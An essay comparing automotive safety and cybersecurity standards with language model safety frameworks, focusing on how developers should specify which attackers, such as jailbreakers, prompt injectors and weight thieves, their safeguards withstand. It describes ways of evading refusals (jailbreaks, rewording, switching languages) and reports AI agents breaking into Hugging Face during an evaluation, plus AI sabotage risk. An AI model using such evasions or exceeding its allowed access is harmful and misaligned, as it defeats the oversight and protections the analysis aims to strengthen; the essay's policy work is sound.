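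Engineers who decide to reduce a risk set a cybersecurity goal. If they decide to share or retain it instead, they must write a cybersecurity claim that gives their reason, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain. A reviewer can then see what the carmaker left uncovered and why, and the carmaker can monitor whether the reason still holds after the car goes on sale.

Breier and Hou give an example from a hypothetical car design. Someone with physical access could tamper with the chip that controls the interior lights, but could get the same result with ordinary equipment by sending commands straight down the wire to the lights. Protecting the chip would therefore gain nothing. The engineers retain the risk and record their assumptions that the chip shares no secrets with other parts and controls only the lights. If a later model also used the chip to unlock the doors, the second assumption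 would fail and the engineers would have to reassess the risk. Breier and Hou would also reopen such a decision when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

A claim for the Jeep might have read, "We retain this risk because the attack would take experts more than six months." That would have been accurate before the researchers published and badly out of date afterwards, but a reader could have seen which fact the decision depended on. A language model developer, who also has to leave some attackers uncovered, could write its claim the same way. However, a claim does not improve a poor decision. Costantino and colleagues warn that a company could adopt insecure practices and still produce every document the standard requires.

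The standard also describes cybersecurity assurance levels, from CAL1 to CAL4, which resemble the integrity levels in ISO 26262. In the standard's example, engineers derive the level from the impact and from how close the attacker has to get to the car. A higher level calls for more rigorous engineering work, but the level does not specify which attackers the car will withstand. A companion specification, which BSI lists as awaiting approval, comes closer to doing so. It introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack path should have once the security measures are in place. A target of "low or below", for example, means that the easiest remaining attack must score at least 20.

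### Three methods that disagree

The other two methods in Annex G ask different questions about an attack. The attack vector method considers only the attacker's distance from the target. An attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent network medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The third method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for rating software flaws. It multiplies a constant by four numbers:

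E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs, and U for whether a user has to do something. A result of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility.

Engineers who rated the Jeep hack by attack vector would call its feasibility high, because it came over a network. CERT/CC, a centre that publishes security advisories, noted that the attacker needed access to the Sprint mobile network, so a cautious analyst might class the vector as adjacent and the feasibility as medium. The attack potential method rates the feasibility as very low. With the other time scale, that method gives a total of 16, or medium, if the remaining three factors score zero. A carmaker could defend any of these ratings by citing a published method.

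Costantino and colleagues cite a comparison by Powley and co-authors, which found that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable and that a poor choice can lead to misinformed decisions. Breier and Hou give attacks that need physical access as an example. V is 0.20 for these attacks, so even with the other three numbers at their maximum, the CVSS formula gives 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91. That is below the threshold of 1.05, so every physical attack gets a feasibility rating of very low, however weak the car's defences are. The attack vector method gives physical attacks the same rating by definition.

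The attack potential method can give the same physical attack, against the same defences, any of the four feasibility ratings. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check a car computer runs on its own software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it. For someone repeating it, the attack scores 21 (low) if they have to remove the part from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed, 15 (medium) if they work in a repair workshop, and 11 (high) if they use their own car.

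Breier and Hou also examined ten successful published attacks on car components, from 2008 to 2025, all of which needed physical access. The attack vector and CVSS methods would have rated every one as very low. Because the sample includes only successful attacks, it cannot show how often a very low rating is wrong. It does show that both methods give a well-protected part the same rating as one with an open debug port.

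Engineers who agree on the attack potential method can still disagree about the points. Costantino and colleagues rated four attacks on an electric window using their own evenly spaced scale, from 1 to 4 for each factor, and two came out as low feasibility. On the Annex G points, the same judgements about time, skill and access give those two attacks totals of 35 and 31, which both count as very low feasibility. Analysts' judgements also vary. Breier and Hou cite an industry complaint by Greiner and colleagues that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

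Defenders of the standard can answer that all three methods are only examples, and that companies may choose or adapt them. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, accept that the methods are recommendations but don't think this is a strong reason to ignore them, since they represent the state of the art. They also found some evidence that different schemes can agree when they compared the attack potential method with HEAVENS, a scheme that many companies use and that leaves out elapsed time. Across all 256 combinations of the other four factors, the two gave the same rating in 189 cases (74%). HEAVENS gave the more cautious rating in 55 cases and the less cautious one in 12, and the ratings never differed by more than one level.

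This result is less reassuring than it looks because Röttgermann and colleagues set the points for elapsed time to half the sum of the other four factors instead of varying time separately. Their data therefore cannot include an attack that takes a long time but needs little else, as the Jeep hack arguably did. If that hack needed only time and an expert, their formula would give it 3 points for time, whereas the Annex G table gives 19. Its total under their formula would be 9 and its feasibility high, which matches the HEAVENS rating.

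### Owners and insiders

In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) object that the standard's methods come from office computing and misjudge attacks by a car's owner. Their example is reprogramming an engine's control unit, which owners do to get more power or to cut running costs, for instance by disabling emission controls. The owner has free access to the car and unlimited time, but the attack vector method gives the attack a low feasibility rating because it is physical. They cite an industry report that such attacks happen often. Physical attacks also never call for an assurance level above CAL2, even when their impact is severe.

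These owners also don't clearly fit the standard's phrase "malicious intent", since someone who wants a faster van may not wish to hurt anybody. The standard rates damage to road users, so an attack by owners on their own cars can seem out of scope. Breier and Hou argue that such an attack matters whenever other people bear the damage, as when an owner disables a speed limiter.

Oberti and colleagues propose adjusting the ratings with data from social media. Their software searches Twitter for hashtags about engine tuning and the removal of emission filters, measures how much attention the posts get, and changes the attack vector ratings for owner-approved attacks accordingly. In their demonstration, physical reprogramming was prominent in the full set of posts, but in recent posts owners had moved to using the diagnostic socket. A second version estimates the market for an attack by multiplying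 the number of likely buyers by the highest price they would pay. The system is a proof of concept, and the volume of posts measures how much people want a modification rather than how hard it is to make. But a score for effort leaves out demand, which would have been useful to know for the Jeep as well.

Part of their criticism is too broad, because they describe the standard's weights as fixed when the values in Annex G are only examples. The attack potential method can also work well for attacks by owners if engineers remember to consider them. In Costantino and colleagues' example, they rate access as difficult for an attack on the electric window through the diagnostic socket. This gives a total of 17 Annex G points, which is medium feasibility. If the attacker owns the car, access is unlimited, so the total falls to 7 and feasibility is high.

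Breier and Hou therefore ask engineers to declare at the start which kinds of attacker they are considering. They propose five profiles and give each a level of access:

- The owner has unlimited access (0 points).
- A repair workshop has moderate access (4 points).
- An unauthorised third party has difficult access (10 points).
- An analyst who buys a spare part and studies it in a laboratory has unlimited access (0 points).
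- A remote attacker's access depends on what the network can reach.

If several profiles could cause the same damage, engineers use the one with the widest access. They also assume the attacker is repeating a known method unless they have evidence that each car requires new work.

The proposal also changes who has to produce evidence. Breier and Hou argue that a very low rating amounts to a claim of strong resistance, "whether or not anyone has checked it". Under their rules, engineers give a part no credit for resisting an attack until they have evidence of the required kind, and a description of the part's defences does not count. In their made-up design, a security chip stores keys that are unique to each car. If the supplier provides a summary of a test that covers this chip and its configuration, the attack scores 27 and the risk value is 2. Without the summary, the same attack scores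 8 and the risk value is 5.

Breier and Hou have not tested whether separate teams following these rules would reach the same ratings. They derived their default scores from published attacks and acknowledge that other analysts might choose different scores.

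## Sorting the people who might misuse a language model

Breier and Hou ask car engineers to declare which kinds of attacker they are considering before they rate anything. A language model developer needs a longer list, because many of the people who could do harm with a model, or come to harm through one, attack nothing. A first version might have eight entries:

- A user trusts a wrong answer, such as a mistaken dose for a child's medicine.
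- A user in distress gets replies that make the distress worse.
- A curious user tries to make the model say something forbidden, to see if it will.
- A user plainly asks for help with something harmful.
- A user who wants such help works around the safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak.
- A third party hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them when someone else asks it to read the document. This is known as prompt injection.
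- Someone downloads a model whose weights the developer has released, and retrains it so that it stops refusing. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers.)
- A thief copies weights that the developer has kept private.

The word "misuse" has two meanings here that hardly overlap. Under SOTIF, a driver who misuses a car means no harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the word for a user who "intentionally instructs" an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The wrong dose would probably fall under what they call "mistakes", which they leave out of the paper because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. A car engineer would therefore read a scope clause that covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as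 including careless users, while an AI researcher could read it as including malicious ones.

Here is how the eight people fare under the car definitions:

| Person | Foreseeable misuse (covered by SOTIF) | Feature abuse (excluded from SOTIF) | Attack (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts a wrong answer | Yes | No | No |
| Is in distress | Yes, unless self-harm counts as intended harm | No | No |
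| Tests limits out of curiosity | Arguable | Arguable | Only if a safeguard is an asset |
| Plainly asks for harmful help | No | Yes | Only if a safeguard is an asset |
| Works around safeguards to do harm | No | Yes | Only if a safeguard is an asset |
| Plants instructions in a document | No | No | Yes |
| Retrains released weights to stop refusals | No | Depends on the licence | Only if a safeguard is an asset |
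| Steals private weights | No | No | Yes |

If the developer advertises medical answers, a parent who relies on one for a dose is using the product as intended, and a wrong dose is a functional insufficiency. SOTIF covers the case whether it counts as intended use or misuse. Someone who steals private weights is an attacker in the ordinary sense, but the car standard excludes the back-end servers where those weights are stored. Retraining a model is a deliberate alteration, which ISO doesn't count as misuse, and the comparison with cars fits released weights poorly in other ways too.

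The user who plainly asks for harmful help is hard to classify because neither SOTIF nor the cybersecurity standard covers them. SOTIF excludes this person on two grounds, intending harm and committing feature abuse. Under the ISO/SAE definition, an attack must compromise some property of an asset, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. When the model answers a plain request for weapon instructions, its weights are still secret, its software is unaltered and the service is running normally.

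The request counts as an attack only if the safeguard is itself the asset. ISO/SAE would more naturally call refusal training or a classifier a "cybersecurity control", meaning a measure that modifies risk, and controls exist to protect assets. But the standard defines an asset broadly, as any object that "has value, or contributes to value", and a safeguard arguably contributes to the value of a product that the developer could not responsibly sell without it. An engineer could then list the safeguard as an asset whose integrity needs protection. The standard also requires the damage to affect a road user, so the developer would have to replace "road user" with anyone the answer could hurt. The definitions allow this reading, though they were clearly written with something else in mind.

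### The driver who rams people on purpose

The closest case on the road is a driver who deliberately steers a defect-free car into a crowd. Standards bodies and governments address this threat mostly through measures outside the car.

ISO's *Security and resilience — Vehicle security barriers — Part 1* (2023) sets out how to rate a street barrier against vehicle attacks by crashing a driverless test vehicle into it once. The tester describes the threat by the vehicle's type, mass and speed. The standard does not apply to slow nudging, explosives, hand tools or interference with the barrier's controls. A buyer can therefore tell which attack the rating covers, information that most safety claims about language models lack.

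Grand-Clément, Jordan and colleagues (2021) looked mainly at rented and shared vehicles in *Study into measures to prevent terrorist attacks with vehicles*, written for the European Commission. They note that ramming takes little or no training. Of the ten gaps they identified, they judged that three contributed most to the threat: weak identity checks in online booking, patchy information sharing between rental companies and the police, and the lack of stricter rules, like those for trucks, for renting vans and large cars. All three concern who can get hold of a vehicle. The equivalent control for a language model is checking who opens an account.

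In November 2025, Germany's parliament closed a petition calling for new cars to detect people, stop, and stay stopped for an hour (Bundestag, 2025). The petition cited attacks on Christmas markets. The petitions committee saw no need for action and gave two main reasons. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that drivers be able to override emergency braking, for example so that they are not stranded on a level crossing. Current systems also cannot distinguish people from objects with certainty before a collision, which makes them unsuitable for preventing deliberate collisions.

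Engineers at the German firm IAV had already built a prototype that removes the driver's override. In *Amok Safety Lock (ASL)*, Graciano, Kvesic and colleagues describe software that monitors the pedals, the steering wheel and nearby pedestrians. It classes the driver's intention as "nefarious" if the driver fails to brake or steer away from a collision. Once the car has left the road at 10 to 80 km/h and no collision-free path remains, the software brakes the car to a standstill, sounds the horn and flashes the lights. In tests with a real car and virtual pedestrians, the car stopped even though the driver kept accelerating. The tests largely left out faulty sensor data, and the engineers acknowledge that current regulations would have to change before anyone could sell the system.

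The software, which nobody has yet put on sale, cannot detect intention, so it judges drivers by their conduct. It would give a driver who has fainted the same "nefarious" label as a terrorist, but that mistake does no harm because the car should stop for both. Other mistakes would let an attacker get past the safeguard, as a jailbreak does with a language model. According to the engineers, any attempt to avoid the collision prevents the braking, even an inadequate one, so an attacker who knew the rule could presumably touch the brake and carry on. Someone who drove down a crowded street without leaving the road would not trigger the braking either.

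Emergency braking exists mainly for drivers who fail to react, but it can also limit the harm from a deliberate attack. The Next Web (2021) reports that the truck in the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market had such a system and stopped early, potentially saving many lives. A safeguard against carelessness can therefore work against malice too, but it would be rash to claim that it will, because the next attacker can override it.

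Of the Bundestag's two reasons, the first hardly applies to language models, since no treaty gives users the right to override a refusal. The second applies more strongly, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The scale also differs. Graciano and colleagues count about 78 terrorist ramming attacks from 1973 to 2018, which killed 281 people. Society can deal with a danger of that size through barriers and rental checks. A model developer has much less reason to assume that somebody else will handle its malicious users.

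### Is a malicious request a safety problem or a security problem?

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety or AI security should handle malicious users, which matters in practice because the two fields collect different evidence. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. They illustrate the difference with a message that may change in transit. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a matching checksum unless the computation requires a secret key.

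Lin and colleagues treat a user's reliance on wrong medical advice as a safety problem, and an attacker's use of prompt injection to get past a model's filters as a security problem. They place deliberate misuse under security, which would include a plain request for harmful output. Yet their definition of AI security requires an attack on the system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and a plain request is hard to describe as such an attack. They also list content filters among the mechanisms of safety, so on their account building a filter belongs to safety and preventing people from getting past it belongs to security.

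Another test classifies problems by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) takes this test from Bloomfield and Rushby and proposes separating the two concepts in Chinese, where one word covers both. When a model answers a plain request for weapon instructions, the system harms its environment, so this is a safety problem by direction but a security problem by intent. The two tests agree about the wrong dose and the stolen weights but disagree about the person making this request, whom the car standards miss. A jailbreak involves both kinds of harm, since the user first defeats part of the system and the system then harms other people.

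Some authors avoid the dispute by leaving attackers out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning part of a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. It does not cover security because SOTIF excludes "antagonistic attacks". The paper states this openly, and a research demonstrator has no real pedestrians to protect. For a car on sale, the same exclusion would leave a large gap in the safety case. An attacker can display a pattern that disturbs a camera's object detection, and a pedestrian the camera misses for that reason is in as much danger as one it misses in bad light.

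Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, used the SOTIF process to study exactly such attacks. They argued that the 2019 version of SOTIF left security out, and that ISO/SAE 21434 did not address specific threats such as attacks on sensors. (The second half of this argument is weaker, because the cybersecurity standard's definition of an attack seems wide enough to include jamming a radar. What it lacks is a method for working out what the jamming does to the car.)

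Their example was emergency braking in a car with radar, cameras and a laser sensor. They began as safety engineers would, with five constraints, including that the car must brake in time for the nearest object ahead. They used these to derive 21 control actions that could break a constraint, and then 15 hazard scenarios. They considered attackers only after that. They sorted known sensor attacks from the literature into 11 types and matched them to the causes of the hazards, which gave 102 attack scenarios.

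In one simulation, a pedestrian walked out from behind stationary vehicles while someone jammed the car's radar. A car using radar alone was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was closer or its signal was stronger. With the jammer at 30 metres and a fixed strength, the car using radar alone crashed, while one that also used its camera stopped in time. Shimizu and colleagues could therefore use distance and signal strength to describe which attackers the car withstands. They did not rate how hard the attacks were to carry out, and their catalogue contains only attacks that had already been published. But their order of work would suit a language model well, with the harmful answers listed first and then every known way of getting them, whether by accident, plain request or jailbreak.

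Documenting safety and security separately is harmless as long as someone checks where they affect each other. In Zhao's example, a safety case claims that a self-driving system has a mitigation for every identified hazard, but an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes the system's perception thresholds. This security failure defeats the safety claim. Reviewers who thought only about hazards might ask whether the hazard list was complete but never ask for evidence about the signature check.

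### Two ways to close the gap

A developer could widen foreseeable misuse to include people who mean harm. The definition in ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), expressly allows for intentional misuse. The standard also covers risks to data and systems security, so a manufacturer can deal with a careless nurse and a hacker in one process. It requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk as well as each risk separately, which would partly address Koopman and Widen's complaint that carmakers never add up the total. Under this approach, a developer could not exclude people from the analysis just because they have bad motives.

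The main drawback of applying these rules is that ISO requires manufacturers to estimate the probability of harm. Nobody can do this well for malicious use, and any estimate may change once a successful method becomes widely known. The wording may also not cover malice, since the usability standard for medical devices excludes sabotage. Some of the usual remedies for misuse also stop working when the user is malicious. For example, a warning label may help a careless user, but a malicious user can infer from it that the answer is worth having.

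The alternative is to treat every evasion of a safeguard as an attack path and rate the effort it takes, without estimating its probability or explaining the attacker's motive. Even a plain request can be rated this way. It takes under a day, needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and is open to anyone at any time, so it scores 0 on the attack potential scale, which means high feasibility.

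One drawback of treating the safeguard as the asset is that it rewards developers for leaving safeguards out. A developer who never trained the model to refuse some dangerous request has no asset to list and so no attack to report, which gives the least protected model the shortest list of attacks. Developers can avoid this problem by starting from harmful answers, as Shimizu and colleagues start from hazards. It is harder to avoid treating innocent people as attackers. A chemistry teacher who rewords a question after a refusal has evaded a safeguard, and a developer who bans accounts for evasion may ban the teacher. Effort scores also leave out how many people will try an attack. Someone who trusts a wrong answer is not evading a safeguard, so the developer would still need a separate analysis of misuse.

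### A rule for borderline people

Given that the developer needs both kinds of analysis, the practical question is who goes into which. No standard supplies a rule for this. One that avoids most of the costs would follow the braking prototype and go by what people do, leaving aside why they do it:

1. If the person interferes with something they have no right to use, such as private weights or another user's conversation, treat it as an attack.
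2. If an ordinary request is enough to get the harmful answer, treat it as foreseeable misuse, whatever the motive.
3. If the person has to get around a safeguard, treat it as an attack and rate the effort, again whatever the motive.
4. If a person fits more than one description, analyse both and require evidence for both.

Sorting must not by itself remove anyone from the safety claim. A developer who wants to leave somebody out should have to record that as a retained risk, with a reason, as carmakers do under ISO/SAE 21434. Otherwise, developers could easily exclude the people who are hardest to stop by classifying what they do as "feature abuse".

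The rule is based on the evidence each case needs. For ordinary requests, that is a count of harmful answers across thousands of varied questions, and for evasions, it is a measure of the skill and time they take.

A user in distress may ask the model about self-harm. SOTIF excludes people who intend harm, and a literal reading could remove this user from the analysis, although few users need protection more. Under the rule, the question is an ordinary request and so counts as foreseeable misuse. If the model declines to answer and points to a helpline, and the user then says the question is for a novel, the user has got around a safeguard with almost no effort and now belongs in both analyses. The developer has to show how the model handles such conversations in general, and cannot dismiss the second message as the work of an adversary.

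Suppose a curious student spends a weekend getting a model to produce forbidden instructions, with no intention of using them, and posts the prompt online. Under SOTIF, engineers could argue at length about whether this was misuse or feature abuse. Under the rule it is an attack, because the student had to defeat a safeguard. The student's harmless motive makes no difference to anyone who copies the prompt. The developer should give separate ratings to finding the prompt, which took a weekend, and pasting it, which takes a few seconds.

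The rule is weakest when it is unclear whether a request is an evasion. A question in Swahili may come from someone who speaks Swahili, or from an English speaker who has heard that the model refuses less often in other languages. The developer sees the same text in both cases. It is safer to count a request as ordinary if someone who wasn't trying to evade anything could plausibly have sent it. The developer then has to show that the model handles the request properly, and can't use the English speaker's extra effort to support the safety claim.

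## What AI developers and official guidance already say about which attackers are covered

Several AI developers already publish rough scope clauses in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that explain when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so their wording also matters outside the companies.

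### The weapon maker and the jailbreaker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is unusually explicit about attackers. It required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. An appendix adds that these people have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic compares what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023.

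The policy describes the person who makes the weapon fairly well, but it describes the person who writes the jailbreak much more loosely, and that is who the safeguards have to withstand. Anthropic requires red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It does not define "realistic", and it states in a footnote that it is not trying to specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark.

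Anthropic's reason is that a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company monitors its users and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. This is a fair point about the pass mark, since a jailbreak that works for an hour does less harm than one that works for a month. But it doesn't explain why the policy leaves out how many hours an attacker is assumed to spend. That assumption is about the attacker, so a company can state it without setting a pass mark.

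The weapon maker and the jailbreaker may be different people, since a biology graduate can paste in a jailbreak prompt that a stranger wrote. A reader who thinks the safeguards only have to stop people with "basic technical backgrounds" will therefore expect too little of the safeguards. A scope clause has to describe both people and say whether the weapon maker can get help from the jailbreaker.

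### Who might steal the weights

Anthropic lists the types of attacker that its ASL-3 Security Standard covers for theft of model weights: hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Two groups are out of scope. One is state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through a new attack method or a compromised insider. The other is "a small number (~10)" of non-state actors with state-level resources who can build new attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker.

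Anthropic's exclusions come close to the retained risk of the car cybersecurity standard, because Anthropic records a reason for them. It expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a model that helps undergraduates may add little. Tests could also show that a model does help state programmes, in which case the exclusion would lose its basis. The reason doesn't cover the possibility that a state could pass stolen weights to somebody who would benefit from them.

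The list is much weaker on resources. The policy gives no budget, headcount or time for an "organised cybercrime group", which could be three people with rented malware or a business with salaried staff. A tester hired to imitate such a group would have to invent these figures. The policy also separates two kinds of state programme by whether the attack is targeted, which a defender may only learn after the attack.

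### The footnote about insiders

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed which employees the ASL-3 protections needed to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with those protections (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2 both list "internal employees" as in scope, with a footnote. In the version 2.1 footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

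The important change is in the definition of "sophisticated", which depends on access rather than skill. Anthropic applies the word to any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access, so an expert hacker in the sales department who lacks both is a basic insider. In the terms of the attack potential method, Anthropic excluded people by their window of opportunity, although "sophisticated" suggests expertise. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who could request access but has not yet done so fits both.

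Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision, amending a footnote" on its page of policy updates. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees could get access, which the policy doesn't state. At a company that trains and studies models, it could be a large share of the technical staff. Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic still describes the standard as protection against theft by "non-state adversaries". An engineer who steals weights to sell them is a non-state adversary, so anyone who read only that summary would think the standard covered this person.

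Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog. The weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft is. Few employees could steal the weights, so they do not change the risk much. A model able to automate junior AI research also triggers the standard, but the danger there is mostly sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft.

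The first reason is only half convincing. Universal jailbreaks are probably the more likely route, since anyone with an account can try to find one. But the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the number of eventual users, because one thief can publish the weights and nobody can recall them. Anthropic's reason for excluding state programmes doesn't apply to an aggrieved engineer, who has no weapons experts on hand and might pass the weights to people who would benefit a great deal from the model.

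Organised criminals remain in scope, and an obvious way for them to reach the weights is to steal or buy the login of an employee who has access. Such employees are out of scope, and the footnote doesn't make clear which rule applies when a criminal uses an employee's login. Under the car standard, a threat scenario gets the rating of its easiest attack path, so a claim about criminals would have to include this one. It is also unclear whether an "insider" must work for Anthropic or could work for a company whose data centres hold the weights.

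Anthropic may have changed which attackers were covered to fit its safeguards, but there is also evidence that it disclosed the change honestly. It published the new text, a marked-up comparison with the old one and an argument that outsiders could criticise. A company that wanted to hide the change could have kept the old footnote and interpreted it generously. Anthropic had also begun preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them.

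However, Anthropic loosened a requirement just before relying on it for the first time. It does not explain in the changelog why the change came that week, or state whether its security met the older wording. If it did, the edit removed a promise the company was already keeping, perhaps because keeping it was expensive. Otherwise, the company would have fallen short of its own policy without the edit. A security assessment against version 2.1, dated before 14 May, would show which is true.

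Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the narrowing, but it seems to have understated the change by calling it "minor". Readers could not check that judgement without knowing how many employees the footnote excluded.

### What the current version keeps

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as its current policy. This version is based on a complete rewrite in February, which separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the recommendations but does not commit to doing so alone.

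In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the person with a basic technical background survives almost word for word, though only for chemical and biological weapons. The year and the funding from the old appendix are gone. So is the list of weight thieves in and out of scope. The policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument about certain attackers, who become more capable as the model does:

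- For a model that helps people make known weapons, the argument should cover individual users and "relatively small teams".
- For a model that can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it should cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers.
- For a model that can automate the work of top research teams, it should cover every user, including those backed by leading states, and malicious insiders with the highest level of access. Controls on employees should extend to the chief executive.

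Insiders with access are therefore covered again, but only at the last of these thresholds. There, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The stronger standard, that even insiders with the highest access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, is only a recommendation. For known weapons, the recommended precautions are against "opportunistic" theft, which is close to the wording version 2.2 used for ASL-2, its lower level of security. Anthropic's own plan is stricter, since the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Part of that promise is set relative to an earlier safeguard, with classifiers "at least as robust as" its first ones. Anthropic can keep that part of the promise even if attackers get better and the protection gets worse in practice.

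Some descriptions have become more exact. In a footnote, the example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. For theft at the same threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly at level 4 on the scale that RAND, a US research institute, set out in its 2024 report on securing model weights. RAND tied level 4 to an operation by about 100 experienced people with a year, up to $10 million and state resources behind them. Citing the scale specifies the attackers' number, budget and time, but readers have to look these up.

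In the policy, Anthropic also proposes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. This new kind of exclusion leaves out attackers because they are supervised, regardless of their ability. A safety claim that used it would need evidence that the supervision works, much as a claim limited to vetted researchers needs the researchers to actually be vetted.

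According to an appendix, Anthropic now prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make "and what sorts of actors it should address", because fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. That reasoning supports scope clauses, so it is a pity that the old list is gone. The details may reappear in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months and which must specify the relevant threat models. Anyone checking which attackers are covered has to read the latest report alongside the policy.

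Anthropic has also tried describing an adversary by reference to a real group of people. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants, numbering in the hundreds, in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September. A group of known size, working on known dates, is a much more precise standard than a "realistic" attacker. But bounty participants may not resemble people seeking weapons, and Anthropic expected that it might later face attackers too sophisticated for its existing methods to simulate.

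### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This is nearly the same person as the undergraduate Anthropic describes, and the threshold has the same limitation, because it describes the person the model helps but doesn't specify how much time or skill the jailbreaker has.

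The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's old list of hacktivists, criminals and spies would not have covered those agents.

OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Given "the right tools and access", Astra can find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing it at every stage.

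This threshold hardly describes a human attacker, which is reasonable because the user's own hacking skill matters much less if the model supplies the expertise. The remaining difference between users is their ability to get past the safeguards or to get an account with fewer of them, so a developer who wrote "novice hackers" in the scope clause for such a model would be describing the wrong skill.

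In the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for actors with low to medium resources. It doesn't specify their expertise, whereas OpenAI defines its novice by expertise and gives no budget. An unemployed virologist would therefore fit Google DeepMind's description well and OpenAI's poorly. If a developer means to include the virologist, a claim that its model gives no dangerous help to "low-resourced actors" is stronger than it looks.

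### What governments ask developers to write down

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. It advises developers to state what the safeguards must achieve before gathering evidence. This statement should include the outcomes the safeguards must prevent, the threat actors and attack scenarios in scope, and the assumptions behind them. The order is sensible because a developer who picks the attacker after seeing the test results can choose one the model withstands. The advice is voluntary, and the developer still chooses the attacker.

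The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, commits the companies that sign it to part of this. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its security measures are meant to withstand. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders, and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

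A signatory therefore can't exclude insiders by staying silent. It still has to decide how capable an insider its measures should withstand, so a dispute like the one over Anthropic's footnote could also arise under the Code. The Security Goal covers security, such as protecting weights, whereas most people who misuse a model will do so through an account. For jailbreaks, the Code calls for mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, but it has no similar requirement to specify the attackers.

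### The five factors, mostly blank

The table shows how much each document specifies about the five factors of the attack potential method. "Version" refers to Anthropic's policy, money counts as equipment, and a dash means the statement does not specify the factor.

| Statement | Time | Expertise | Knowledge of the target | Opportunity | Equipment and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, weapon maker | Up to 1 year | Basic technical background | – | Full access to the model | "Funding", no amount |
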